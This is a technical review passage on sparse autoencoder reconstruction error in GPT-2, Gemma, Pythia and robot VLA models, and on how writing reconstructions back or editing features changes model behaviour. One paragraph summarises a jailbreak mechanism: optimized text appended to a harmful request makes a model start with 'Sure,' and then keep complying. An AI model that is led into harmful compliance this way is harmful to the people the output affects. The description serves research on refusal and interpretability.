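The linear relation at the start of this section holds only for small changes, and a reconstruction error need not be small. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, tested larger changes by rotating an early-layer activation of GPT-2 small towards random directions while keeping its length fixed. KL barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, where the squared distance from the original activation is 47% of the activation's squared length. In the small example, x̂ is only 9° away from x. They found no such plateau when they started from an artificial vector drawn from a normal distribution.

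They propose error correction as the explanation. A model that stores more features than it has dimensions must give them overlapping directions, so each active feature slightly affects the readings of others. Later layers would then need to suppress small disturbances. The plateaus fit this theory, but Heimersheim concedes they may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on inputs unlike its own activations.

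Part of the flatness also comes from the measure. KL grows with the square of a small change, so any curve of KL against distance starts out flat. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found a step-like KL curve even when they perturbed the activation right before the model turns it into scores, where no later layer could correct the error. They therefore measured the distance between final-layer activations instead. On this measure the plateau has a slope, though a gentler one than the rise that follows, so an error inside a plateau still has a small effect.

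Other work describes plateaus as parts of larger regions. *Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions of the residual stream that correspond to classes of very similar outputs. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) describes a similar pattern when an experimenter moves gradually from one input text to another. The later activations can stay almost the same for most of the way and then change abruptly.

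In write-back, an error therefore matters most if it puts x̂ past the edge of the region containing x. J can't be used to tell whether this happens, because it describes only the slope at x. Deep inside a plateau, the slope is small in every direction, so the linear estimate predicts almost no change even for an error long enough to cross the edge. Two errors with the same length and the same J e can therefore have very different effects. Edges might also explain why Gurnee found so many ordinary reconstructions alongside so many very harmful ones, but his experiment did not test this.

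Giglemiani and colleagues mainly studied artificial activations assembled from SAE features, but they also tested plain reconstructions. For each of 1,000 ten-token texts, they moved the last token's activation at layer 1 towards a target in steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final activation changed fastest.

| Target | Average step, fixed step length | Average percentage of the way to the target |
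|---|---|---|
| Genuine activation of another text | 41.1 | 51.6 |
| SAE reconstruction of that activation | 41.5 | 53.3 |
| Random vector with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 65.0 |

The last column comes from a second run in which each step covered one hundredth of the distance to the target. In both runs, the model responded to reconstructions much as it did to genuine activations. Reconstructions also had plateaus around them. The small delay suggests that the reconstructions lose some information, as Giglemiani and colleagues note.

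So a reconstruction usually seems to be a plausible activation, at least at one early layer of GPT-2 small, but it isn't necessarily equivalent to the activation it replaces. The test measured how far one must move towards x̂ before the output changes. It did not compare the outputs at x and x̂. In the small example, (2.9, 1, 0) could be a normal activation for a sentence in which "is" is the right word. The model would process it as usual and still give the wrong answer for the sentence at hand.

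### Linear and nonlinear error

Larger models have given more evidence about the error itself. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked how much of e one can predict from x with a single matrix B (plus a fixed offset, left out here), chosen to make the average of ‖e − Bx‖² as small as possible. This splits the error into

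e = Bx + r

where Bx is the linear error and r is the nonlinear error.

The small example contains both kinds. The SAE has no feature for the third axis, so the third coordinate of e always equals the third coordinate of x, and a matrix can copy it exactly. On the first axis, the L1 penalty causes an error equal to the whole coordinate when the coordinate is between 0 and α/2 (here 0.1), and equal to α/2 when the coordinate is larger. No matrix can reproduce this error, because it rises with the coordinate and then stays constant.

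Engels and colleagues fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage, the tendency of reconstructions to be too short, could explain little of this. If B captured only shrinkage, Bx would point in the same direction as x, but their cosine similarity was only about 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction).

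As SAEs got wider, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear error in the middle layers stayed about the same when the number of active features was fixed. If this trend continues, widening SAEs will not eliminate the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also kept the decoder and replaced the encoder with a slower search for better feature values. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not its main cause.

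Engels and colleagues tested whether later layers ignore the nonlinear error as noise by restoring one part of the error at a time. They replaced x with x̂ + Bx in one run, which restored the linear part, and with x̂ + r in another, which restored the nonlinear part. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each part recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little extra for the linear part. Later layers therefore don't simply ignore the nonlinear error. This result is consistent with the small example because each part is spread over many directions and the loss is an average over many tokens, so sensitive and insensitive directions can balance out. They may not balance out for a particular token.

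*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the decomposition on Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs had a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. We would expect this if much of the linear error consists of features that an SAE could have learned but had no room for, since a specialized SAE has fewer subjects to cover with its features.

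### What the error contains

Some of the missing information may be active on nearly every token, so representing it would constantly take up some of the few features an SAE can use at a time. Gurnee's example is a token's position in the text, which GPT-2 small represents in about 20 dimensions. Reproducing it exactly would take about 20 active features on every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) supports the idea that such signals come from the model itself. The study removed from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B the directions spanned by SAE features that were active unusually often. A new SAE trained on what was left had far fewer constantly active features, while removing the directions of an equal number of rarer features had no comparable effect. These are signals that the SAE did capture, so the result is only indirect evidence about what ends up in the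 error.

Curved features may also explain some of the error. Language models can arrange days of the week or months in a circle, which a dictionary of straight directions represents poorly. Suppose an SAE places 12 features evenly around a circle and can activate only one of them at a time. A point halfway between two adjacent features is then 15° from either, and the SAE misses it by 26% of its length. Doubling the number to 24 reduces this to 13%. Activating two features would remove the error, but would leave one fewer active feature to represent other information. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) investigates whether such structures make SAEs scale badly and leave more unexplained. It treats this as a hypothesis to test.

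*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines theoretically which features even an optimal SAE can leave out. A feature can stay in the error if it varies widely while the SAE's own features are off, but not if it appears only together with a feature the SAE has. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, an optimal SAE with a "dog" feature must mix some of the labrador direction into that feature, even if the two directions are at right angles. Omitted information can therefore also distort the SAE's own features. The paper finds that SAEs trained on web text violate its condition when applied to computer code, which suggests that their errors on code still contain structure a better dictionary would capture.

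The error may also contain intermediate results from which later layers compute the features they need. The post *what is the functional role of sae errors* (2025) examines how Gemma-2 2B predicts the verb in sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate …". It starts with a circuit, a set of features and error terms that should be enough for the task while everything else stays at its average value. Removing the residual stream's error terms from the circuit destroyed its performance, and restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers repaired it completely. The largest error term, at layer 17, also strongly influenced a "plural subject" feature at layer 18.

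A less interesting explanation is that, without the error terms, later layers may receive an input so unusual that they fail to compute those features, whether or not the error contained anything specific to the sentence. However, inserting the error terms from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the opposite verb form, so they do seem to carry information about the sentence. Both explanations could be partly right. Restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error, as Engels and colleagues did when measuring the loss, would help to distinguish them.

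## From shifted predictions to different behaviour

The measurements above compare p and q on existing text, so both runs receive the same tokens at every position, even when their predictions differ. During generation, a write-back that changes one token also changes the model's input at every later step.

### How quickly outputs diverge

Suppose the program always picks the most likely token, and the write-back has a 1% chance of changing that token at each step, independently of the other steps. A 200-token output then stays the same throughout with probability

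0.99^200 ≈ 0.13

so about 87% of such outputs diverge somewhere. On average, the first change comes at the 100th token. For some SAEs, 1% is optimistic. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's best case for Llama-3-8B, the top tokens agreed at 67% of positions, which would put the first change at about the third token.

The independence assumption probably makes the 87% too high. A write-back changes the top token most easily where two tokens are nearly tied, and some texts contain many more near-ties than others. If half of the outputs had a 2% chance of a change at each step and the other half had none, the average rate would still be 1%, but only 49% of outputs would diverge.

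If the program samples its tokens, even two unobserved runs will usually produce different texts, unless they use the same random numbers. The comparison is then between P and Q, the probabilities of whole outputs without and with the write-back. Their KL divergence is the sum of the per-token values,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[KL(p_t‖q_t)]

where E averages over texts that the original model writes. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this sum into a limit on behaviour. For any yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model refuses a request,

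|P(outcome) − Q(outcome)| ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

At 0.0001 nats per token, a 200-token output has a total KL of 0.02 nats, and the frequency of any outcome can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 2 nats and the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The ordinary TopK SAE in Zeng and colleagues' comparison probably had a KL of about 0.2 nats per token. For an SAE like that, the only way to find out whether a behaviour changes is to generate outputs and count how often it occurs.

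### The key–value cache

The text is only one route by which a write-back affects later tokens. In each attention part, the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, from every token's residual stream. It compares a later token's query vector with these keys to determine how much of each value that token receives. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so programs normally store them in a key–value cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

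If a hook replaces the residual stream after layer ℓ, the layers above ℓ compute their keys and values from x̂ instead of x, and the cache stores the altered versions. In the small example, the 0.5 on the third axis never reaches those layers, so attention from later tokens cannot retrieve it there. The keys and values of the layers up to ℓ don't depend on the write-back, so they stay unchanged until a token changes, after which every layer processes a different text.

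Removing the hook after 100 tokens therefore doesn't return the model to the unobserved run. The hook no longer replaces the activations of new tokens, but attention in the upper layers still uses the altered keys and values from the first 100. If no token has changed yet, the researcher can discard the cache, run the text through the model again without the hook, and recover the original state up to rounding. If a token has changed, rerunning the text only shows how the model normally processes a text it might never have written without the hook. The researcher would have to go back to the first changed token and generate again from there.

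### Different words, same outcome

Two outputs can differ in wording and still agree on everything the researcher cares about. One solution to an arithmetic problem may end with "so she has 12 left" and another with "12 remain", but both give the same answer.

A single changed token can also settle the outcome, so the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to the number of changed outcomes. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak et al., 2024) describes attacks that append optimized text to a harmful request so that the model's reply begins with "Sure,". Once a model has started this way, it rarely switches to a refusal, because the most likely next tokens continue the compliant answer. When "Sure" and "Sorry" are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability could therefore decide whether the model complies.

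The same work reports benchmark scores for Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from 2024, with an SAE attached and no feature edited, a check that is rarely done. The SAE reconstructs the residual stream after the sixth layer and has 24,576 features, 32 of them active per token. The benchmarks are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TruthfulQA, which has questions about common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which has grade-school maths problems that the model solves in writing.

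| | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.80% | 65.00% | 82.50% |
| SAE attached, no steering | 66.46% | 66.25% | 85.67% |

The meaning of these numbers depends on whether the second run kept the error term, which the paper leaves unclear. In its description of the method, the next layer receives the reconstruction plus the error term. The error term is optional in the appendix, however, and the paper doesn't specify which version the comparison used. If the run included the error term, the model received x, so the differences would have to come from rounding or from some difference in how the two evaluations ran, rather than from reconstruction loss.

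The run probably left out the error term. O'Brien and colleagues treat the similar scores as a sign that they trained the SAE well, but even a useless SAE would leave the scores unchanged if the error term were included. The MMLU result also suggests that the term was left out. The benchmark has about 14,000 test questions, so a fall of 2.34 points means a net loss of over 300 correct answers, which is more than rounding is likely to cause.

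On that reading, write-back slightly harmed one benchmark and may have helped another. The gain on GSM8K is about 42 problems out of 1,319. Perhaps 42 answers changed from wrong to right, or perhaps 142 did and 100 others changed from right to wrong. In either case, a researcher trying to explain one of the model's mistakes could be studying a run in which the model didn't make it.

The paper's refusal results don't isolate the effect of write-back, because they compare the original model, without an SAE, with a model that has an amplified refusal feature. At the stronger of the two main settings, refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark rose from 58.33% to 96.02%, and MMLU fell to 35.98%. Even if the error term was missing throughout, most of the MMLU drop must come from the amplified feature.

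### Robot policies

Robots provide a harder test because each action changes the model's next input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. After the arm moves, the model receives new images, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or time runs out. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

Jin and colleagues tested SAEs on two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5, using LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks in four suites. They trained a separate SAE for each suite and layer, wrote its unedited reconstruction back into the residual stream, and ran ten rollouts per task. π0.5 has a vision-language backbone that processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert that generates the movements. "Live features" below means the share of the SAE's features that are ever active.

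| Model part | Layer | Variance explained | Live features | Success, no SAE | Success, write-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 backbone | 5 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 96.5% |
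| π0.5 backbone | 11 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 16 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0 | 99.7% | 40.6% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| π0.5 action expert | 5 | 99.7% | 14.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 11 | 98.4% | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 17 | 95.9% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

With an SAE at layer 16 of OpenVLA that explains 99.9% of the variance, the robot never completes a task, while an SAE that explains less, at layer 17 of π0.5's action expert, leaves the robot's success rate unchanged. The results don't seem to depend on the particular training run. When Jin and colleagues trained three SAEs from different random starting points for OpenVLA's layer 31, success on one suite averaged 32%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 76% without an SAE.

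They attribute the failures to the way OpenVLA represents actions, which is as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 bins that stand for ranges of movement. A small error in an early layer can change which bin is chosen, and the effects compound over many steps. A task of 100 steps takes 700 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a change per token, 99.9% of rollouts would contain at least one wrong bin. π0.5 instead outputs a sequence of continuous movements, so a small internal error can result in only a slightly different path.

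Choosing wrong bins doesn't fully explain a success rate of zero. Each bin covers about 0.4% of the range if all are equally wide, so a shift to the neighbouring bin would barely change the arm's movement. The errors must either select distant bins or shift the actions consistently in one direction. Jin and colleagues' description of the failed rollouts suggests a consistent shift. The policy usually collapses to near-zero actions, so the robot stops, the camera keeps showing the same scene, and nothing in the input prompts the model to move again. A language model continuing its own text can also get stuck, but a stationary robot gets no new information.

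### Other possible causes

The low share of live features in OpenVLA's deeper layers is a possible confound, since an SAE with mostly dead features may lack the ones the task needs. It cannot be the whole explanation, because success is also zero at layer 0, where 94.1% of the features are live. Comparing shares can also mislead, because OpenVLA's SAEs have 32,768 features and those for π0.5's action expert have 1,024. OpenVLA's layer 16 has about 1,000 live features, while layer 5 of the action expert has only about 150, yet success at that layer stays at 95.8%.

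Reconstruction is also harder for some of the SAEs than for others. All of them keep about 64 features active, but OpenVLA's activations have 4,096 dimensions, those of the π0.5 backbone 2,048 and those of the action expert 1,024. The active features can therefore span four times as large a share of the dimensions in the expert as in OpenVLA. Even with high variance explained, OpenVLA's reconstructions could also have large errors outside a few dominant directions, as those in Qwen-2.5-7B do. Measuring the variance explained outside those directions would show whether they do.

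Jin and colleagues found direct evidence that OpenVLA's SAEs lose relevant information. They averaged the SAE features over each rollout and trained a classifier on the averages to predict whether the rollout had succeeded. On one suite, its balanced accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 97.6% for a classifier trained on the original activations. Guessing would score 50%. On the other three suites, the gap was between 1.6 and 10.2 points. The location of the hook also matters, as it did in Marks and colleagues' grammar test. On the suite with the largest gap, writing back only the output of layer 31's feed-forward part left success at 83%, compared with 67% for the residual stream.

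OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions instead of bins. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that it succeeded in 80% of rollouts when each token's activation was replaced with its SAE reconstruction, while the original OpenVLA's success rate dropped to 0% at every layer except the last. The comparison supports Jin and colleagues' explanation based on bins, although the two experiments probably differed in other ways too.

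π0.5's success rates shouldn't be read as proof that write-back left its behaviour alone. A robot can take a different path and still put the bowl on the plate. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenVLA by switching off single features while keeping the error term. Among pairs of rollouts that both succeeded, the arm's path deviated from the unedited one by an average of 1.84 cm for randomly chosen features and 4.47 cm for features linked to particular events in the task. They didn't make this comparison for unedited write-back in π0.5, so its path may have changed as well.

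### One reconstruction for many tokens

The SAEs discussed so far encode each token separately. Grant and colleagues compared this with mean pooling, in which the SAE encodes the average of a group of activations. In π0.5's action expert, the group is the 50 action tokens that represent 50 successive steps of movement. The table gives the success rates on LIBERO when they replaced the activations with each type of reconstruction. The first column of figures averages their baselines for the four suites. The baselines may come from separate runs, so small gaps mean little.

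| Model | No SAE | One reconstruction per token | Mean-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |

In a separate sweep over π0.5's layers on one suite, pooling reduced success from 93.8% to 8.9%. Pooling fails here because even a perfect SAE can only return the average, so approaching an object, gripping it and finishing the task all look the same in the reconstruction. The pooled SAE for π0.5 still explained more than 95% of the variance, but that score presumably compares the reconstruction with the average, so it would not measure what the averaging removed.

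Grant and colleagues also tried a training loss that encourages similar features at neighbouring moments. It raised the average cosine similarity between codes from one moment to the next from 0.86 to 0.997, making them almost identical. In three of the models the SAE still explained at least 97% of the variance, but success fell in every model they tested.

According to the paper, X-VLA and GR00T tolerate mean pooling as long as the reconstruction is written back as a residual, and residual write-back removes the collapse on these two models and on OpenVLA-OFT. The likely reason is that each token keeps its own activation and receives only a correction, which preserves the differences between tokens. But in the table, X-VLA and GR00T don't collapse under ordinary replacement, and X-VLA does much better with pooling than without, so the clearest support for the claim comes from OpenVLA-OFT,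 where success under replacement was 7%. The paper doesn't list π0.5 among the models on which residual write-back removes the collapse.

The two studies also got different results for π0.5. When each token was reconstructed separately, the model's success rate was 81% in Grant and colleagues' comparison and above 95% in Jin and colleagues'. One possible reason is that Jin and colleagues trained a new SAE for each suite, on rollouts of the same tasks they later tested. An SAE meant to cover more situations may do worse on any one of them.

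In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into two late layers of the action expert while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The replacements were therefore normal activations, but from the wrong situation. Over 1,968 episodes, the arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time and completed the task in front of it in only 2.6% of cases. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. In a test on a physical arm, they moved the target object 10–15 cm from its position during the recording, and the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. An SAE error is usually far smaller than this change, but the experiment shows that smooth, purposeful behaviour is no evidence that the model received the right activation.

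### After the hook comes off

π0.5 makes it possible to see how far the key–value cache can carry a change. The action expert reads the backbone only through the backbone's stored keys and values, so any edit to the backbone has to pass through them. Jin and colleagues switched off 16 randomly chosen active features in the backbone at once. Averaged over the four suites, success fell by 46 percentage points when they did this at layer 0, by 12 at layer 5 and by 4 at layer 11. At layer 16 it didn't fall. This matches the mechanism described above, since an edit after one layer can alter only the keys and values of later layers, and after layer 16 only one layer remains. They skipped that last layer because the model discards its output once the cache is complete.

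In another experiment, they edited the action expert for only part of a rollout. They switched off one high-ranking feature at layer 17 in 12 tasks, using 15 starting positions per task from which the unmodified policy had succeeded.

| When the feature was off | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| An earlier period of 30 steps | 58.3% |
| Last 30 steps before expected completion | 71.1% |
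| Last 10 steps before expected completion | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps, random feature instead | 91.7% |

After the earlier period, the policy ran on its own activations again, yet 42% of the rollouts failed. Altered keys and values are an unlikely cause, because π0.5 builds a new cache when it processes new camera images. The remaining explanation is that the state of the world had changed. The arm may be in the wrong place or the object may have fallen, and the policy has to continue from there, much as a language model has to continue from a changed word.

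The experiment doesn't show that early interference is worse in general. Jin and colleagues chose the earlier period so that the feature would be as active as possible, and switching it off then probably removed more from the activations than it did near the end. The 91.7% success rate with the random feature also suggests that a few of the starting positions were already unreliable. The rate was only 26.7% on one task and averaged 98% on the other eleven.

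## Editing features while keeping the error term

Jin and colleagues kept the error term in their edit, so they could attribute those failed rollouts to the feature they had switched off. Writing back the edited reconstruction alone would have removed both the feature and the error term. At two of the four layers tested in OpenVLA, even an unedited reconstruction reduced the success rate to zero, so switching off a feature this way could not have lowered it further.

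### Deriving the edit

The error-preserving edit, x′ = x + Dec(z′) − Dec(z), has a simpler form. The decoder only adds up weighted directions and a fixed offset, and the offset cancels:

x′ = x + Σ (z′_i − z_i) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i. Features whose weights stay the same contribute nothing to the sum. We can switch off feature i by subtracting z_i d_i from the activation, without computing e.

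Some papers use this short form, which keeps the error term without computing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the contributions of chosen features from the residual stream, then runs the rest of the model. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) does the same in a model of 3D shapes, with a factor that sets how much of the feature to remove. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, edit vision encoders, which turn each patch of an image into a vector. They multiply a feature's weight by γ, so the vector changes by (γ − 1) z_i d_i. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and a negative γ reverses the sign of its weight. They chose not to decode the edited code directly, because reconstruction errors in all dimensions would mix with the effect of the chosen feature. They edit only the patches where the feature is strongest and leave the other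 patches' vectors unchanged.

The edit is easy to get wrong in code. Some SAEs rescale activations, for instance those in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which subtract a mean vector and divide by a fixed number α. A change computed in such an SAE's units has to be multiplied by α before it goes back into the model. A program that explicitly computes the error term e must do so before the edit. If it takes x − Dec(z′) as the error and adds this to Dec(z′), the result is x again, and the edit silently does nothing.

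### Which run to compare with

In the small example, the gap between the scores of "is" and "are" was w · x, with w = (0.2, 0, −4). Suppose a researcher switches off the first feature by changing its weight from 2.9 to 0.

| Run | Later layers receive | Gap ("is" minus "are") |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1, 0.5) | −1.4 |
| Unedited reconstruction | (2.9, 1, 0) | 0.58 |
| Reconstruction, first feature off | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
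| Error-preserving edit, first feature off | (0.1, 1, 0.5) | −1.98 |

The feature favours "is", because the first entry of w is positive. The researcher wrongly concludes that it favours "are", because the gap is 1.4 higher in the edited reconstruction than in the original run. But the edited reconstruction lacks both the error term and the feature. Removing the error term raised the gap by 1.98, and removing the feature lowered it by 0.58.

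The researcher can separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction error by comparing the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, which gives 0 − 0.58 = −0.58. Comparing the error-preserving edit with the original run gives the same difference, −1.98 − (−1.4) = −0.58.

The two answers agree here because the gap is a linear function of the activation. Write δ for the feature's contribution z_i d_i, and let F now stand for a single score such as the gap. The two measured effects differ by

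[F(x̂ − δ) − F(x̂)] − [F(x − δ) − F(x)]

If F is linear, possibly with a constant added, the two brackets are equal. If F is slightly curved, their difference is about eᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. Dropping e can therefore change how strongly the later layers respond to the feature.

Starting from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation can reverse a conclusion, even when both comparisons are sound. Suppose the later layers also subtract the product of the first and third coordinates from the gap. The original gap is then −1.4 − 1.5 = −2.9, and the error-preserving edit gives −1.98 − 0.05 = −2.03, so removing the feature now raises the gap by 0.87. In x̂ the third coordinate is zero, so the product is zero with or without the feature, and removing the feature still lowers the gap by 0.58. In the original model the feature favours "are" on this input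 because it interacts with the 0.5 that the SAE misses, and an experiment that starts from x̂ cannot detect that interaction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, switch off or strengthen features at layer 7 of GPT-2 small while the model reads film reviews, and measure how the score of "wonderful" changes relative to that of "awful". They use the unedited reconstruction as their baseline, which keeps the general damage from write-back out of the result. The effects are still measured in the spliced model, and whether they carry over to the original model depends on the curvature.

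Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, keep the error term e in all their interventions, on four model-SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. They predict the effect of an edit by multiplying it by the gradient of the output at the original activation, which assumes the output responds linearly. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, so the response to removing one feature rarely curves enough to change its sign. The response to e might curve more, since e can be much longer than one feature's contribution, but the experiment didn't vary e.

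Xie and Al-Moubayed, by contrast, found that attribution scores (estimates of how much each feature matters) mostly agreed poorly with the measured effects. Their scores explain a separate classifier trained on the SAE's features, while the gradients in the other study run through the model's own later layers. This is a more likely reason for the poor agreement than the different baseline. When Guo and colleagues made predictions from a fitted classifier-like probe instead, they got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases.

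### Error terms as nodes in a circuit

Marks and colleagues include the error term in the explanation itself. Their sparse feature circuits are graphs whose nodes are features and error terms at particular layers and tokens, and whose edges represent the effect of one node on a later one. A node's score is the change in a quantity like ln p(are) − ln p(is) when its value is replaced with the one it takes on a contrasting input, such as "The teachers" in place of "The teacher". Measuring every node separately would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients and keep the nodes with the largest ones. They score error terms the same way as features, although an error term is a whole vector and a feature is one number.

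In the small example, with zero as the replacement value, the gap of −1.4 is the sum of 0.58 from the first feature, 0 from the second and −1.98 from the error term. A circuit containing only the features would predict "is". Including the error term gives the right total and shows that most of the decision comes from something the SAE's features don't represent.

To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and compute

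faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average of the measured quantity, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with all nodes averaged. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, while circuits built from individual neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. Counting nodes flatters the features here, because a single error node can carry as much information as a whole activation. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes, and this is where taking away those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

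Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, found the same pattern with a different way of scoring nodes. They used the same model and SAEs and three of the same four sentence types, so their result shows that the finding doesn't depend on the scoring method. It provides little evidence about whether larger models depend on their error terms to the same degree.

The damage alone doesn't prove that the error terms contain anything about grammar either, because removing a large enough piece of a model may hurt any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examined circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with the scoring method from *RelP*. Error nodes are similarly coarse.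 *what is the functional role of sae errors* provides better evidence that they hold something specific. It inserted error terms from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number, which shifted the verb accordingly.

### What is left of a removed feature

That experiment also points to a problem with keeping the error. If e contains information about the subject's number, a researcher who switches off a "plural subject" feature has not removed the plural from the activation. Later layers may still read it from e, and the feature will seem less important than it is.

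An error-preserving edit almost always leaves a small remainder. In the example, the SAE underestimates the first feature by 0.1, so the edit leaves that 0.1 behind. Clearing the whole component along d_1 would give (0, 1, 0.5) and a gap of −2 instead of −1.98, but real features overlap, so this would also damage other features. For example, if two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.3, and the second feature is active at 5 while the first is off, the activation still has a component of 1.5 along the first direction. Clearing that component would remove part of the second feature.

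What remains in the error term could also be harder to recognize. The same post on SAE errors discusses the hypothesis that they contain many "derived" features, which are logical combinations of simpler ones. For example, the error might contain a direction for "plural subject followed by a relative clause", which would remain after the "plural subject" feature was removed. The post's attempts to find such features with linear classifiers were inconclusive.

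Information can also survive in other features. One SAE may use a single feature for information that another SAE, trained on the same layer from a different random start, spreads over several. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests how much this matters in a vision encoder. It pairs each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other, removes each from the original activations, and compares the two changes in the encoder's output. A matched change in the same direction but half the size has an error of 0.25, which just passes. The study also tries combinations of features from the second SAE as substitutes. If an ablation's effect depends heavily on the random start, it partly reflects how one SAE happened to divide up the activation.

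The problem is more serious when an error-preserving ablation leaves the behaviour unchanged. The feature may be irrelevant, or the model may have used the same information from elsewhere, and the experiment doesn't show which. If the ablation does change the behaviour, the error term evidently could not fully compensate for the missing feature.

In several experiments, editing features clearly changed the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues eliminated Pythia-70M's performance on the agreement task by ablating a few nodes from their circuits, even with all error terms left in. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected features that matter when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. It switched them off together at the last token of the prompt and added the original error back. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design. The study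 also removed equally large sets of other features with similar frequency and strength, in 20 random draws, to check whether any edit of that size would lower accuracy.

Another experiment by Marks and colleagues comes closer to testing the error term. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. A circuit for the classifier contained 67 features. When the researchers switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, the match with gender fell to 54.0% (chance is 50%) and the match with profession rose to 88.5%.

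They then trained the edited classifier further on the same skewed data, where gender perfectly predicted the labels. If the error terms had contained an easily readable trace of gender, the classifier could have learned to use it. Instead, the match with gender fell to 52.0%, and accuracy on profession reached 93.1%. This is decent evidence that little usable information about gender remained, although profession predicted the labels just as well, so the classifier could fit them without using gender.

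### Keeping a part that nobody has explained

Even a useless SAE leaves the model unchanged when the error term is included. Critics can therefore fairly say that the output may come mostly from the error term, which nobody has explained.

I think this objection is right, but it counts against the claim that the features account for the behaviour. We can still use the edit to find out what one feature does. Dropping the error term e would replace the run with one that the features do explain, but the original model would still depend on e.

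Error nodes let a researcher report the size of the unexplained part. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes received a smaller share of the total effect with qualitatively better SAEs, and suggested that this share could measure an SAE's quality. Unlike variance explained, it would weight an error by its influence on the behaviour in question. In the small example, the error has 2.5% of the activation's squared length but contributes more than three times as much to the gap as the first feature does.

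### When the old error no longer fits

The error term is computed from the original activation, so it may not fit the activation after an edit. Suppose the error term contains the derived feature for a plural subject with a relative clause, and the researcher switches off "plural subject". The edited activation then lacks the plural-subject feature but still contains a trace of a plural subject, a combination no real text would produce. Later layers may react to this contradiction instead of to the missing feature.

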